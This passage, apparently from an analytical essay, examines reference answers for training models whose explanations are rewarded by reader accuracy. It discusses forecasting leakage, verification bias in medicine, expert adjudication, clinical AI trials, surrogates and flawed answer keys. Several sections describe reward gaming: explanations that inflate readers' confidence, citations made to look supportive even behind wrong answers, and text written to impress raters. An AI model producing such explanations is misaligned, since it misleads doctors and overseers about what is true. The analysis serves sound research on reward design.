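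If the model does know the outcomes, Lee and colleagues propose inventing different ones. A model could read real articles up to a certain date, then fictional reports in which, say, a rocket launch that really succeeded fails instead. Relying on memory would then lead to the wrong answer. It is hard to choose how often the rocket should fail. Lee and colleagues would use a model's own estimate of the chance of failure at the point where the fiction begins. If that estimate is wrong, the failure rate in the invented reports will be off by the same amount, and training on them will teach readers the same error.

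### How outcomes leak into a backtest

When a system trains on past events, both the writer and the reader must be unaware of the outcome. A writer who knew it could simply report it and earn the maximum reward from a reader who had never heard of the event.

The outcome may have been in the writer's training data. Developers publish cutoff dates, but Paleka and colleagues caution that these are guidelines for users, not guarantees. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues gave its cutoff as November in the prompt, it responded with the correct date. They concede that this might have been a guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October. Only events after a model's release are certain to be absent from its training data, although in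 practice it may be enough to use events at least a few months after the official cutoff.

Turtel and colleagues' training questions would not meet the release-date standard, because they date from July 2024 to January 2025 and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues state that all the training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, which may well be true. If some resolved earlier, the training could have rewarded recall as well as judgment.

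Search engines are a second source of leaks. Researchers commonly restrict a search to pages from before the question date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these date filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions and retrieved about 100 pages for each. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

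Many of the pages were old, but their owners had updated them. A database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a box of related stories beside it reported a North Korean launch from December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, so the model could infer that no war had broken out by 2024.

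El Lahib and colleagues then asked a language model to forecast 93 of the questions that had an answer-revealing page. It scored 0.24 both with no pages and with only clean pages, and improved to 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. So on these questions, all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks. The same model also judged which pages leaked. It agreed with human annotators on the severity of the leak for 76% of a sample of documents, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

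These leaks appear in the text a reader would see. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), Zhang, Chen and Stadie split models' written reasoning into single claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. They ran three models on 827 questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so nearly all leaks had to come from the search results. With date-filtered search, 17% to 19% of the weight was on information from after the question date. This fell to 3% to 4% when a second stage checked every claim and built the final forecast from the ones that passed. On older questions, the checks lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Developers could screen explanations the same way before readers see them.

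Afifi and colleagues used three filters. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and lines with later dates, and had another language model judge whatever was left. Strict filtering can leave a model with little information. In one published run, the model tried to open two pages about relations between the US and Iran, but the filter rejected both, so the model based its forecast on little more than general background. El Lahib and colleagues recommend dated snapshots of the web, which preserve each page as it was at the time.

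### Measuring the leaks that remain

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, on the assumption that much better scores before the cutoff indicate memory. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts. Even without leakage, a model's training data is more informative about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year, which produces the same pattern in the scores. Zhang and Stadie proved that no number of backtest scores can separate the two effects without an outside reference.

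One possible reference is the exact cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff indicates that the model remembers outcomes. Another is a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades at a similar rate. To test these references, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated how the events had turned out. Without any planted documents about a question, the copies scored about the same. One document improved the informed copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063, nearly as much as the 0.068 improvement that Future-as-Label reports on Metaculus questions.

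Zhang and Stadie's results for leading commercial models were mostly reassuring but imprecise. Four models showed no significant drop at their cutoffs when compared with models from other developers. One of the four, GPT-5.5, showed a drop of 0.078 in a more sensitive comparison with forecasts that related models had made in real time. The comparisons between developers were unlikely to detect leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so they can't rule out leakage as the source of a reported backtest gain of only a few hundredths.

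Paleka and colleagues describe another leak, which occurs during training. Training a model on the result of an election also gives it some information about who won the primaries. Training on events in date order prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on events up to the day before, so it gets no practice at forecasting further ahead.

### The first answers to arrive are not typical

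Even without any leaks, training on answers as they come in can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose developers ask 100 questions about whether something will happen within five years, such as whether a company will go bankrupt. Each event has a 20% chance of happening. Twenty happen, spread evenly over the five years, so four happen in the first year.

At the end of that year, four questions have resolved, all as "yes". A question can't resolve as "no" until the five years are over.

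| Where the explanation leaves the reader | Brier score on the 4 questions resolved after one year | Brier score on all 100 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.7225 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Explanations that push readers to 95% look almost perfect, while honest ones look terrible. Waiting another three years makes this more convincing, because all 16 answers known by then are still "yes". A model trained on these rewards will learn to make its readers expect every event to happen.

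The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who saw the question in a 2025 backtest, which uses only resolved questions, could infer that the answer was "no". The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this sense, and at least 10% in another.

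They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by now. In the example, developers would set aside the four early answers until the five years are up and then score all 100 questions together. A backtest loses only some data this way, because developers can pick questions whose deadlines have passed, but with a live system they have to wait the full term.

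Developers who can't wait could ask about a shorter period. All 100 questions have a one-year version, and by the end of the year 4 of these have resolved "yes" and 96 "no". An explanation that leads readers to an accurate estimate of 4% now scores 0.038, and one that leads them to 95% scores 0.87 (lower is better). The reward favors accurate explanations again, but it covers only what they say about the first year.

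Lee and colleagues suggest using later market prices as interim answers. After one year, well-informed traders would price the 96 open questions at about 17%, since 16 of those events will still happen. If the four events that have already happened count as 100%, the average across all the questions is 20%. If developers score readers by their squared distance from these values, the best forecast is again 20%, and prices vary less than outcomes. The method depends on the traders being right on average. If they share a misconception, readers score better by sharing it. Medical researchers take a similar risk when they use surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that stand in for later results. Other interim methods need no outcomes, because they compare readers' forecasts with each other or check them for consistency.

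### Six questions and two assistants

An experiment with human forecasters shows how little one can conclude from a handful of outcomes. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about future events, so nobody could remember the answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant throughout and had a chance to earn an extra $100 for accuracy. One assistant had instructions based on the habits of unusually good forecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. Another had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

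Both assistants improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group, so the one designed to advise badly appeared to help about as much as the one designed to advise well. Schoenegger and colleagues then noticed that one of the six questions had produced extreme results. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. They made this comparison after seeing the data and call for more research into how robust the pattern is.

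The help may have come from the assistant's numerical forecasts rather than its reasoning. The control group's assistant was a weaker model and gave no forecasts, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with a good explanation and no number to copy.

The 991 participants could make almost 6,000 forecasts, but there were only six outcomes to score them against. Recruiting another thousand people would have given a more precise measure of what each assistant led people to believe, but no more evidence of whether those beliefs were right.

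Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and a good assistant leaves its readers at 70% while an overconfident one leaves them at 90%. Compared with the good assistant's readers, the overconfident assistant's readers have a Brier score that is better by 0.08 when an event happens and worse by 0.32 when it doesn't. Over six independent questions, the overconfident assistant scores better if at most one event fails to happen, which has a 42% chance. Over 100 questions, its chance of scoring better is about 1%. A reward based on six outcomes would therefore often train a model to be overconfident, however many people read its explanations.

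FutureWorld obtains more than 300 outcomes from each day's questions, but these provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes would, because real questions often depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues note that the 2024 US election affected many questions about politics and the economy in 2025. A forecaster who had treated one candidate's victory as certain would have scored either very well or very badly on all of them. If developers test many models on such questions and keep the one with the best score, they are likely to pick one that was overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods, with different starting dates as well as different questions, so that no single event can decide the result.

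## What can serve as the right answer in medicine?

For most serious medical decisions, rewarding explanations by what happens to the patient would work badly, even though that outcome is the obvious candidate for the right answer. A slow-growing prostate tumour may take ten years or more to cause harm, which is too long to wait for a reward. Treatment also changes the outcome, so a doctor's correct forecast of an illness can look wrong because the doctor then prevented it. And since patients often recover after poor decisions and die after good ones, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was good.

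Researchers who study diagnosis therefore usually compare doctors' judgments with a reference standard, the procedure whose result they accept as the correct diagnosis. For prostate cancer, the standard is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the gland under a microscope. The result comes in days instead of years, before treatment can change it. But a biopsy is unpleasant and carries some risk, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients they already suspect of having cancer.

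### The decision determines who gets tested

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Doctors who have read a model's explanations send 150 patients for a biopsy, which finds 80 cancers. The other 20 patients with cancer go home undiagnosed. After the model is trained further, its explanations lead doctors to send only the 60 surest cases, 57 of which are cancer.

| | 150 flagged | 60 flagged |
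|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 80 | 57 |
| Healthy patients biopsied | 70 | 3 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 43 |
| Correct judgments among biopsied patients | 53% | 95% |
| Apparent accuracy if the records list everyone else as healthy | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| True accuracy among all 1,000 | 91.0% | 95.4% |

Among patients with a biopsy result, accuracy rises from 53% to 95%, even though doctors miss 43 cancers instead of 20. A reward computed from biopsy results alone would therefore favour explanations that discourage doctors from ordering a biopsy whenever they are in doubt. Listing everyone without a biopsy as healthy is worse, because explanations that led doctors to flag nobody would then earn a perfect score.

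In the bottom row, flagging fewer patients scores higher even when all 1,000 have a correct label, because it avoids 67 unnecessary biopsies and misses only 23 more cancers. Plain accuracy counts these mistakes equally, which hardly any doctor would. If a missed cancer counts as much as three unnecessary biopsies, flagging 150 scores higher. But developers can weight only the mistakes that appear in their data, and the missed cancers don't appear there.

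Medical researchers call this verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, testing only the patients with a positive result makes sensitivity (the share of sick people a test catches) look too high and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) look too low. When doctors flag 150 patients in the example, their sensitivity appears to be 100% but is really 80%, and their specificity appears to be zero but is really 92%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

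When patients who seem healthy don't get the reference test, researchers sometimes use a different check for them. In a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 had an angiogram, the X-ray examination that served as the reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers accepted the absence of any sign of a clot during follow-up. A small clot that dissolved without causing symptoms would have counted as no clot, so a model rewarded on such labels could learn that reassurance is usually right.

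It would be better to biopsy a random sample of the unflagged patients and let each of them stand for many others. In the example, doctors could biopsy 85 of the 850 patients they did not flag and count every cancer they found as ten. On average they would find two, which gives the correct total of 20 missed cancers. But about one time in eight they would find none, and equally often they would find at least four and estimate 40 or more. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation of this situation, in which few missed cases turn up, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Sampling also raises an ethical problem, because 85 people would undergo a needle biopsy mainly to improve the data.

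Bail decisions have the same structure. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that only released defendants have labels, and they are not a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that a defendant may have to pay bail before he can leave, so whether he has a label can depend on his money as well as on the judge. Judges also see things in court that never reach the file. If they release people who make a good impression, released defendants will be safer than jailed ones with identical records, and a model trained on the released will underestimate the risk of the rest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can recover exact results if the chance of having a label depends only on recorded information and every type of case has some chance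 of one. Otherwise they may get only a range. Medicine has one advantage over the courts, because a later test can show whether a patient who had no biopsy has cancer, while no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on this research, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. When a model is in training, the old system is an earlier version of the same model. Each update changes which patients doctors send for tests, and therefore which patients have labels for the next update.

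### Asking a panel of experts

A panel of experts can supply a label for every patient, including those who never had a biopsy. The simplest procedure is a majority vote. In adjudication, which is more expensive, the experts also discuss the cases they disagree on, or a senior colleague decides those cases.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much the choice of reference standard matters. They studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale. Whether they grade the disease as mild or moderate can depend on whether a tiny red dot is a microaneurysm (a bulge in a vessel) or a small bleed.

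Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Measured against this consensus, each specialist alone had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were moderate or worse, and a majority vote of their independent grades caught 88.1%. The vote graded the remaining 11.9% too mildly, and only discussion corrected them. If majority votes had been used as labels, an explanation that helped its reader see the disease in those eyes would have lost reward.

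Many of the errors had ordinary causes. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus 193 times. They had missed microaneurysms in 36% of these cases and been misled by artefacts, such as dust on the lens, in 20%. In another 16%, the disagreement was over whether a dot was a microaneurysm or a bleed. The specialists had their own inconsistencies. When looking for signs of swelling near the centre of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters away, while the protocol allowed only one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.)

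The weaker labels also made progress hard to see. Krause and colleagues gave their grading model sharper images and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. For detecting any retinopathy, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was the reference standard, but it barely rose when the majority vote was the standard. A developer who relied on majority votes might have abandoned a change that worked, and a training reward based on those votes would have barely rewarded it.

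An explanation writer trained with consensus labels would learn useful habits, such as warning readers about dust and pointing them to the faint dots that experts overlook when they work alone. It would also learn this panel's conventions. The specialists found the official definitions unclear in places, for instance between moderate and severe disease, and agreed on more precise boundaries. All three said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors are in everyday practice. A reader who put the boundary somewhere else would be marked wrong, even if her patients received the same care.

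Discussion can't supply information that the photograph lacks. Diagnosing the swelling properly generally requires a three-dimensional view or a scan of the retina, so Krause and colleagues used the fatty deposits as a proxy. The panel could agree about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling. The comparison also couldn't reveal a mistake that all three specialists shared, because they had produced the consensus themselves.

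Adjudication is expensive, but developers may not need much of it. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with grades that had not been adjudicated, and used only 3,737 images with consensus grades to choose its settings. Developers of explanations could likewise train mostly on majority votes and use adjudicated cases to decide which version to keep. This would not correct errors that all the versions had learned from the majority votes.

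### Written cases with a settled diagnosis

Researchers can also write up a closed case and ask other clinicians what they would have concluded from the information available at the time. The patient's tests and treatment have already taken place, so these readers' decisions can't hide or change the answer. Most experiments on doctors and AI advice use such cases.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An AI model's predictions,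 with image-based explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model's predictions lowered it, and adding explanations did not significantly help.

A year later Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians a set of complex cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Experts scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points had a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, far above the physicians who could use it. Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons for this gap, including poor prompting and attachment to a first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial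 tested none of them.

A similar trial on managing patients, rather than diagnosing them, was more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases written by experts. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. No biopsy can settle a management decision, so the "right answer" in this trial was the opinion of a panel of experts, who had agreed on a scoring scheme through repeated rounds of consultation.

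None of the GPT-4 trials measured the effect of an explanation separately from the effect of the answer it supports. An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons did, and the explanation added little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the surgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Accuracy was 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction, but this further gain was not statistically significant. A model rewarded for its readers' accuracy on these scans would have learned mostly to state the right answer.

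Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how doctors use such material. The team built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

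Chanda and colleagues had no group that looked at the question a second time without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from the second look alone. The cases where the physicians and CORA disagreed are more informative.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
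| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Decisions were much better with a supportive-looking citation than without one when CORA was right, and much worse when it was wrong. The numbers in the bottom row are small, but the difference is very large.

If training made a citation look supportive in every one of these cases, and physicians then behaved as they did in the left-hand column, about 21 more of them would switch to a right answer in the top row and about 14 more would abandon one in the bottom row. Because this is a net gain of about seven right decisions, a reward for average accuracy would favour citations that always look supportive, including those attached to wrong answers. This calculation is rough, because Chanda and colleagues observed how physicians judged the citations and did not vary the citations at random.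 The result also depends heavily on the mix of cases. CORA was right in 171 of these disagreements and wrong in 48. On harder questions, where those two numbers were closer, the same citations would reduce the reward.

Developers who use written cases therefore have to choose the mix carefully, which is difficult because published cases tend to be instructive or unusual. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, partly because doctors value it for teaching. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 might have seen some of the cases in training, but considers memorization unlikely because the model made frequent errors. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA without human readers on questions from case reports published after the models' training cutoffs. Searching the literature added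 10.9 points to the accuracy of one of its underlying models, Llama 4, compared with 1.4 points on older exam questions. Llama 4 may have gained less on the exam questions because it had memorized some of them, but the two sets of questions also differed in format.

A written case also leaves out part of a doctor's job, because somebody has already decided which symptoms to ask about, which tests to order and which results to mention. An explanation writer rewarded on such cases would practice interpreting facts that somebody else selected, but not telling a doctor what she forgot to ask, such as whether the patient is pregnant.

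### Real patients, and two answers that disagree

Two large studies examined AI advice in ordinary clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care network in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers with three years of medical training see most of the patients there. A tool called AI Consult checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green, yellow or red signal with a reason for the colour and a suggested action, so clinicians read a short explanation. The tool used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

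*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

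Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%. Written cases could hardly have been used to reward this improvement, because they already include the history.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, even though they had trained by video call and had worked examples for every point on the scale. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For diagnosis, these figures imply that when one physician marked an error, a second would have marked one about half the time, compared with about a third of the time for visits in general. Such disagreements largely average out across thousands of visits, but a single rating would be mostly noise if it were used to reward one explanation.

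Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the care. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the advice, while physicians' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. On the measure for history-taking, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician at least as well as a second physician did. It could be an attractive source of inexpensive labels, but it comes from the same developer as the model that gave the advice. The larger reduction may reflect real improvements that physicians missed or a bias toward care that followed advice resembling GPT-4.1's own, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

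Patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients more closely in a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a nearly identical version of the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients after three and fourteen days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Two physicians independently reviewed each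 possible failure, and a third settled disagreements.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have made no difference. The expert panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and clearly preferred those from the AI group. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher in that group for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan.

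So two reasonable candidates for the right answer led to different conclusions about the same tool. Care may have improved in ways the outcome was too crude to detect. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, and two weeks is a short time to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, for example. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

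The panel may also have been rewarding better record-keeping. Its members judged the written record, and clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into it, so some of what the panel rated could have been GPT-4o's own text. The trial's checks on specific decisions offer some support for this reading, since they showed no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs appropriately, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which suggests that at least some prescriptions changed.

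Either answer would be flawed as a basis for rewards. If developers used the panel's ratings, the model could raise its reward by supplying well-phrased notes for clinicians to paste into the record. Hiding the AI's output from the panel would not prevent this, because the pasted text would still be in the record. If developers used the 14-day outcome, two explanations of different quality would nearly always earn the same reward. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so about 995 of every 1,000 visits would have ended the same way with or without the tool.

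The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these visits and partly in another 57.3%, and the panel considered their response justified in 28.4%. By the panel's standard, the tool's advice was usually good and a more persuasive explanation would have improved decisions. A model rewarded on those visits would learn to be more insistent, and whether that helped patients would depend on whether the panel was right.

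### Early measurements in place of late outcomes

When the outcome that matters is years away, medical researchers often use an early surrogate outcome instead. For example, they may measure blood pressure rather than wait to count strokes, or judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink. A surrogate is attractive for training because every patient would have one within weeks or months.

Predicting the later outcome is not enough, however. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the later outcome. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must be related to the outcome, and

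P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment he received doesn't help you predict his outcome any better. The treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of a treatment that improves a measurement but increases deaths. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heart produces many extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The trial's investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to continue taking it or switch to a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that after an average of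 ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also made death more likely, probably by causing more dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm. If a model had been rewarded whenever doctors who read its explanations chose a treatment that suppressed the beats, it would have learned to recommend these drugs and to explain accurately how they improved the electrocardiogram. Patients would have died from following this advice even if every label in the training data had been correct.

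Using several early measurements should make it less likely that a treatment affects the long-term outcome in a way none of them captures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines them into one number, the average long-term outcome among people studied earlier who had the same early measurements and background. The paper estimates this average from a dataset with both early and long-term results, then applies it to a new experiment that has only early results.

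As an example with a single early measurement, suppose that 70% of past patients whose tumours shrank within three months were alive after five years, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose also that doctors who read one style of explanation choose treatments that shrink 60% of their patients' tumours, compared with 50% for doctors who read another style.

First style: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

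Second style: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

After three months, the index predicts that the first style will save three more lives per 100 patients over five years. But suppose these doctors got their better results with a harsher drug, whose side effects lower five-year survival by 5 percentage points without affecting tumour size. True survival is then 53%, lower than with the second style, but the index still predicts that more patients will survive with the first.

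The index gives the right average effect only under demanding assumptions. The experiment must assign the treatment (here, the style of explanation) at random, or as good as random. Prentice's condition, which the harsher drug violates, must hold for the early measurements taken together. The link between early and late results must be the same in the new experiment as in the older data. If five-year survival after shrinkage has improved since the earlier patients were treated, the index will be out of date.

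Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of employment records. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years using only employment in the first year and a half. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full records, because the index leaves out much of the later variation that had nothing to do with the training. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one area of policy and doesn't establish that a similar set of early measurements exists for cancer or heart disease.

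Another problem is that the index estimates only how patients fare on average after doctors read a certain kind of explanation, while a reader-accuracy reward depends on whether each doctor judged her own patient correctly. Developers could instead score each doctor's estimate of five-year survival against the patient's index value, much as they could score forecasts against later market prices. But explanations would then teach doctors to reproduce the statistical model behind the index, and a doctor who took into account something important that was missing from the model would lose reward.

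Training can weaken the link between a surrogate and the later outcome in a way that a single evaluation does not. The test gave the staff of the California programme no reason to maximize an index of early employment. If their pay had depended on it, they could have pushed people into the first available job, and early employment might have stopped predicting a career. Reinforcement learning creates a similar incentive at every update, because it favours whichever explanations raise the early measurements most, however they do so. To find out whether those measurements still predicted later outcomes, developers would need to spend the full five years following some patients whose doctors had read the new explanations.

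## What happens when the answer is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong?

Better tests and longer follow-up help only if a question has one right answer and somebody records it correctly. Some questions are so vague that more than one answer fits. Experts disagree about others for good reasons. Sometimes the recorded answer is wrong.

Vague wording can leave the answer to a question in dispute even when the facts are known. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket offered bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Photographs from a NATO summit in late June showed him in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called this a suit, but many bettors disagreed, and the market's rules did not define the word. Polymarket settles disputes through a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and the market resolved as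 "no". An explanation that led its readers to expect that outfit, and therefore to answer "yes", would have lost reward, while one about how token holders tend to vote would have gained it.

More careful wording can prevent such disputes, but experts may still disagree about the answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote to test AI models. Other experts checked samples of the questions, the question writers replied to objections, and the team estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, and it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed. In several cases, confirming the answer required something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions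 also drew on their writers' own laboratory work, which an outsider can't easily look up.

It isn't always obvious whether an answer key is wrong or a question is vague. One question in the exam concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what the acceptance rate should be if the same model does both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which rechecked the whole exam, changed the answer to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had run the test might still defend the original answer, and could reasonably complain that the question should have specified theory or practice.

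### Errors that fall at random

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and every label has the same chance *r* of being wrong, regardless of the topic or what readers think. Readers whose true accuracy is *a* match the label when both are right or both give the wrong answer.

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*a*

If 20% of the labels are wrong, readers with a true accuracy of 60% score 56%, and readers with a true accuracy of 70% score 62%. The better explanations still score higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. The number of decisions needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so developers need 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. Scores closer to 50% also vary slightly more, which brings the figure to about 3. The decisions must be about different questions, because all readers of one question are scored against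 the same label, even if it is wrong.

So random errors make training less efficient without changing which explanations it favours, at least when the reward counts correct actions. When readers state probabilities, random errors also make training favour explanations that leave readers less sure than they should be. Suppose an explanation rightly leaves its readers 95% sure of an answer. If 20% of labels are wrong, the label will match that answer only 0.2 + 0.6 × 95% = 77% of the time, so readers would get the best average Brier score by saying 77%. Developers who know the error rate *r* can correct for this by applying the same formula to each reader's probability before scoring it.

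### Errors that people share

Experts who write answer keys tend to make the same mistakes as other people. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, as before, but all 20 reflect a popular misconception. One set of explanations is truthful and leads readers to the true answer on 70% of all questions. Another set follows the common view. It does equally well on the 80 correctly labeled questions, but it leads 90% of readers to the key's wrong answer on the other 20.

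| | Truthful explanations | Explanations that follow the common view |
|---|---|---|
| True answers on the 80 sound questions | 56 | 56 |
| True answers on the other 20 | 14 | 2 |
| **True accuracy** | **70%** | **58%** |
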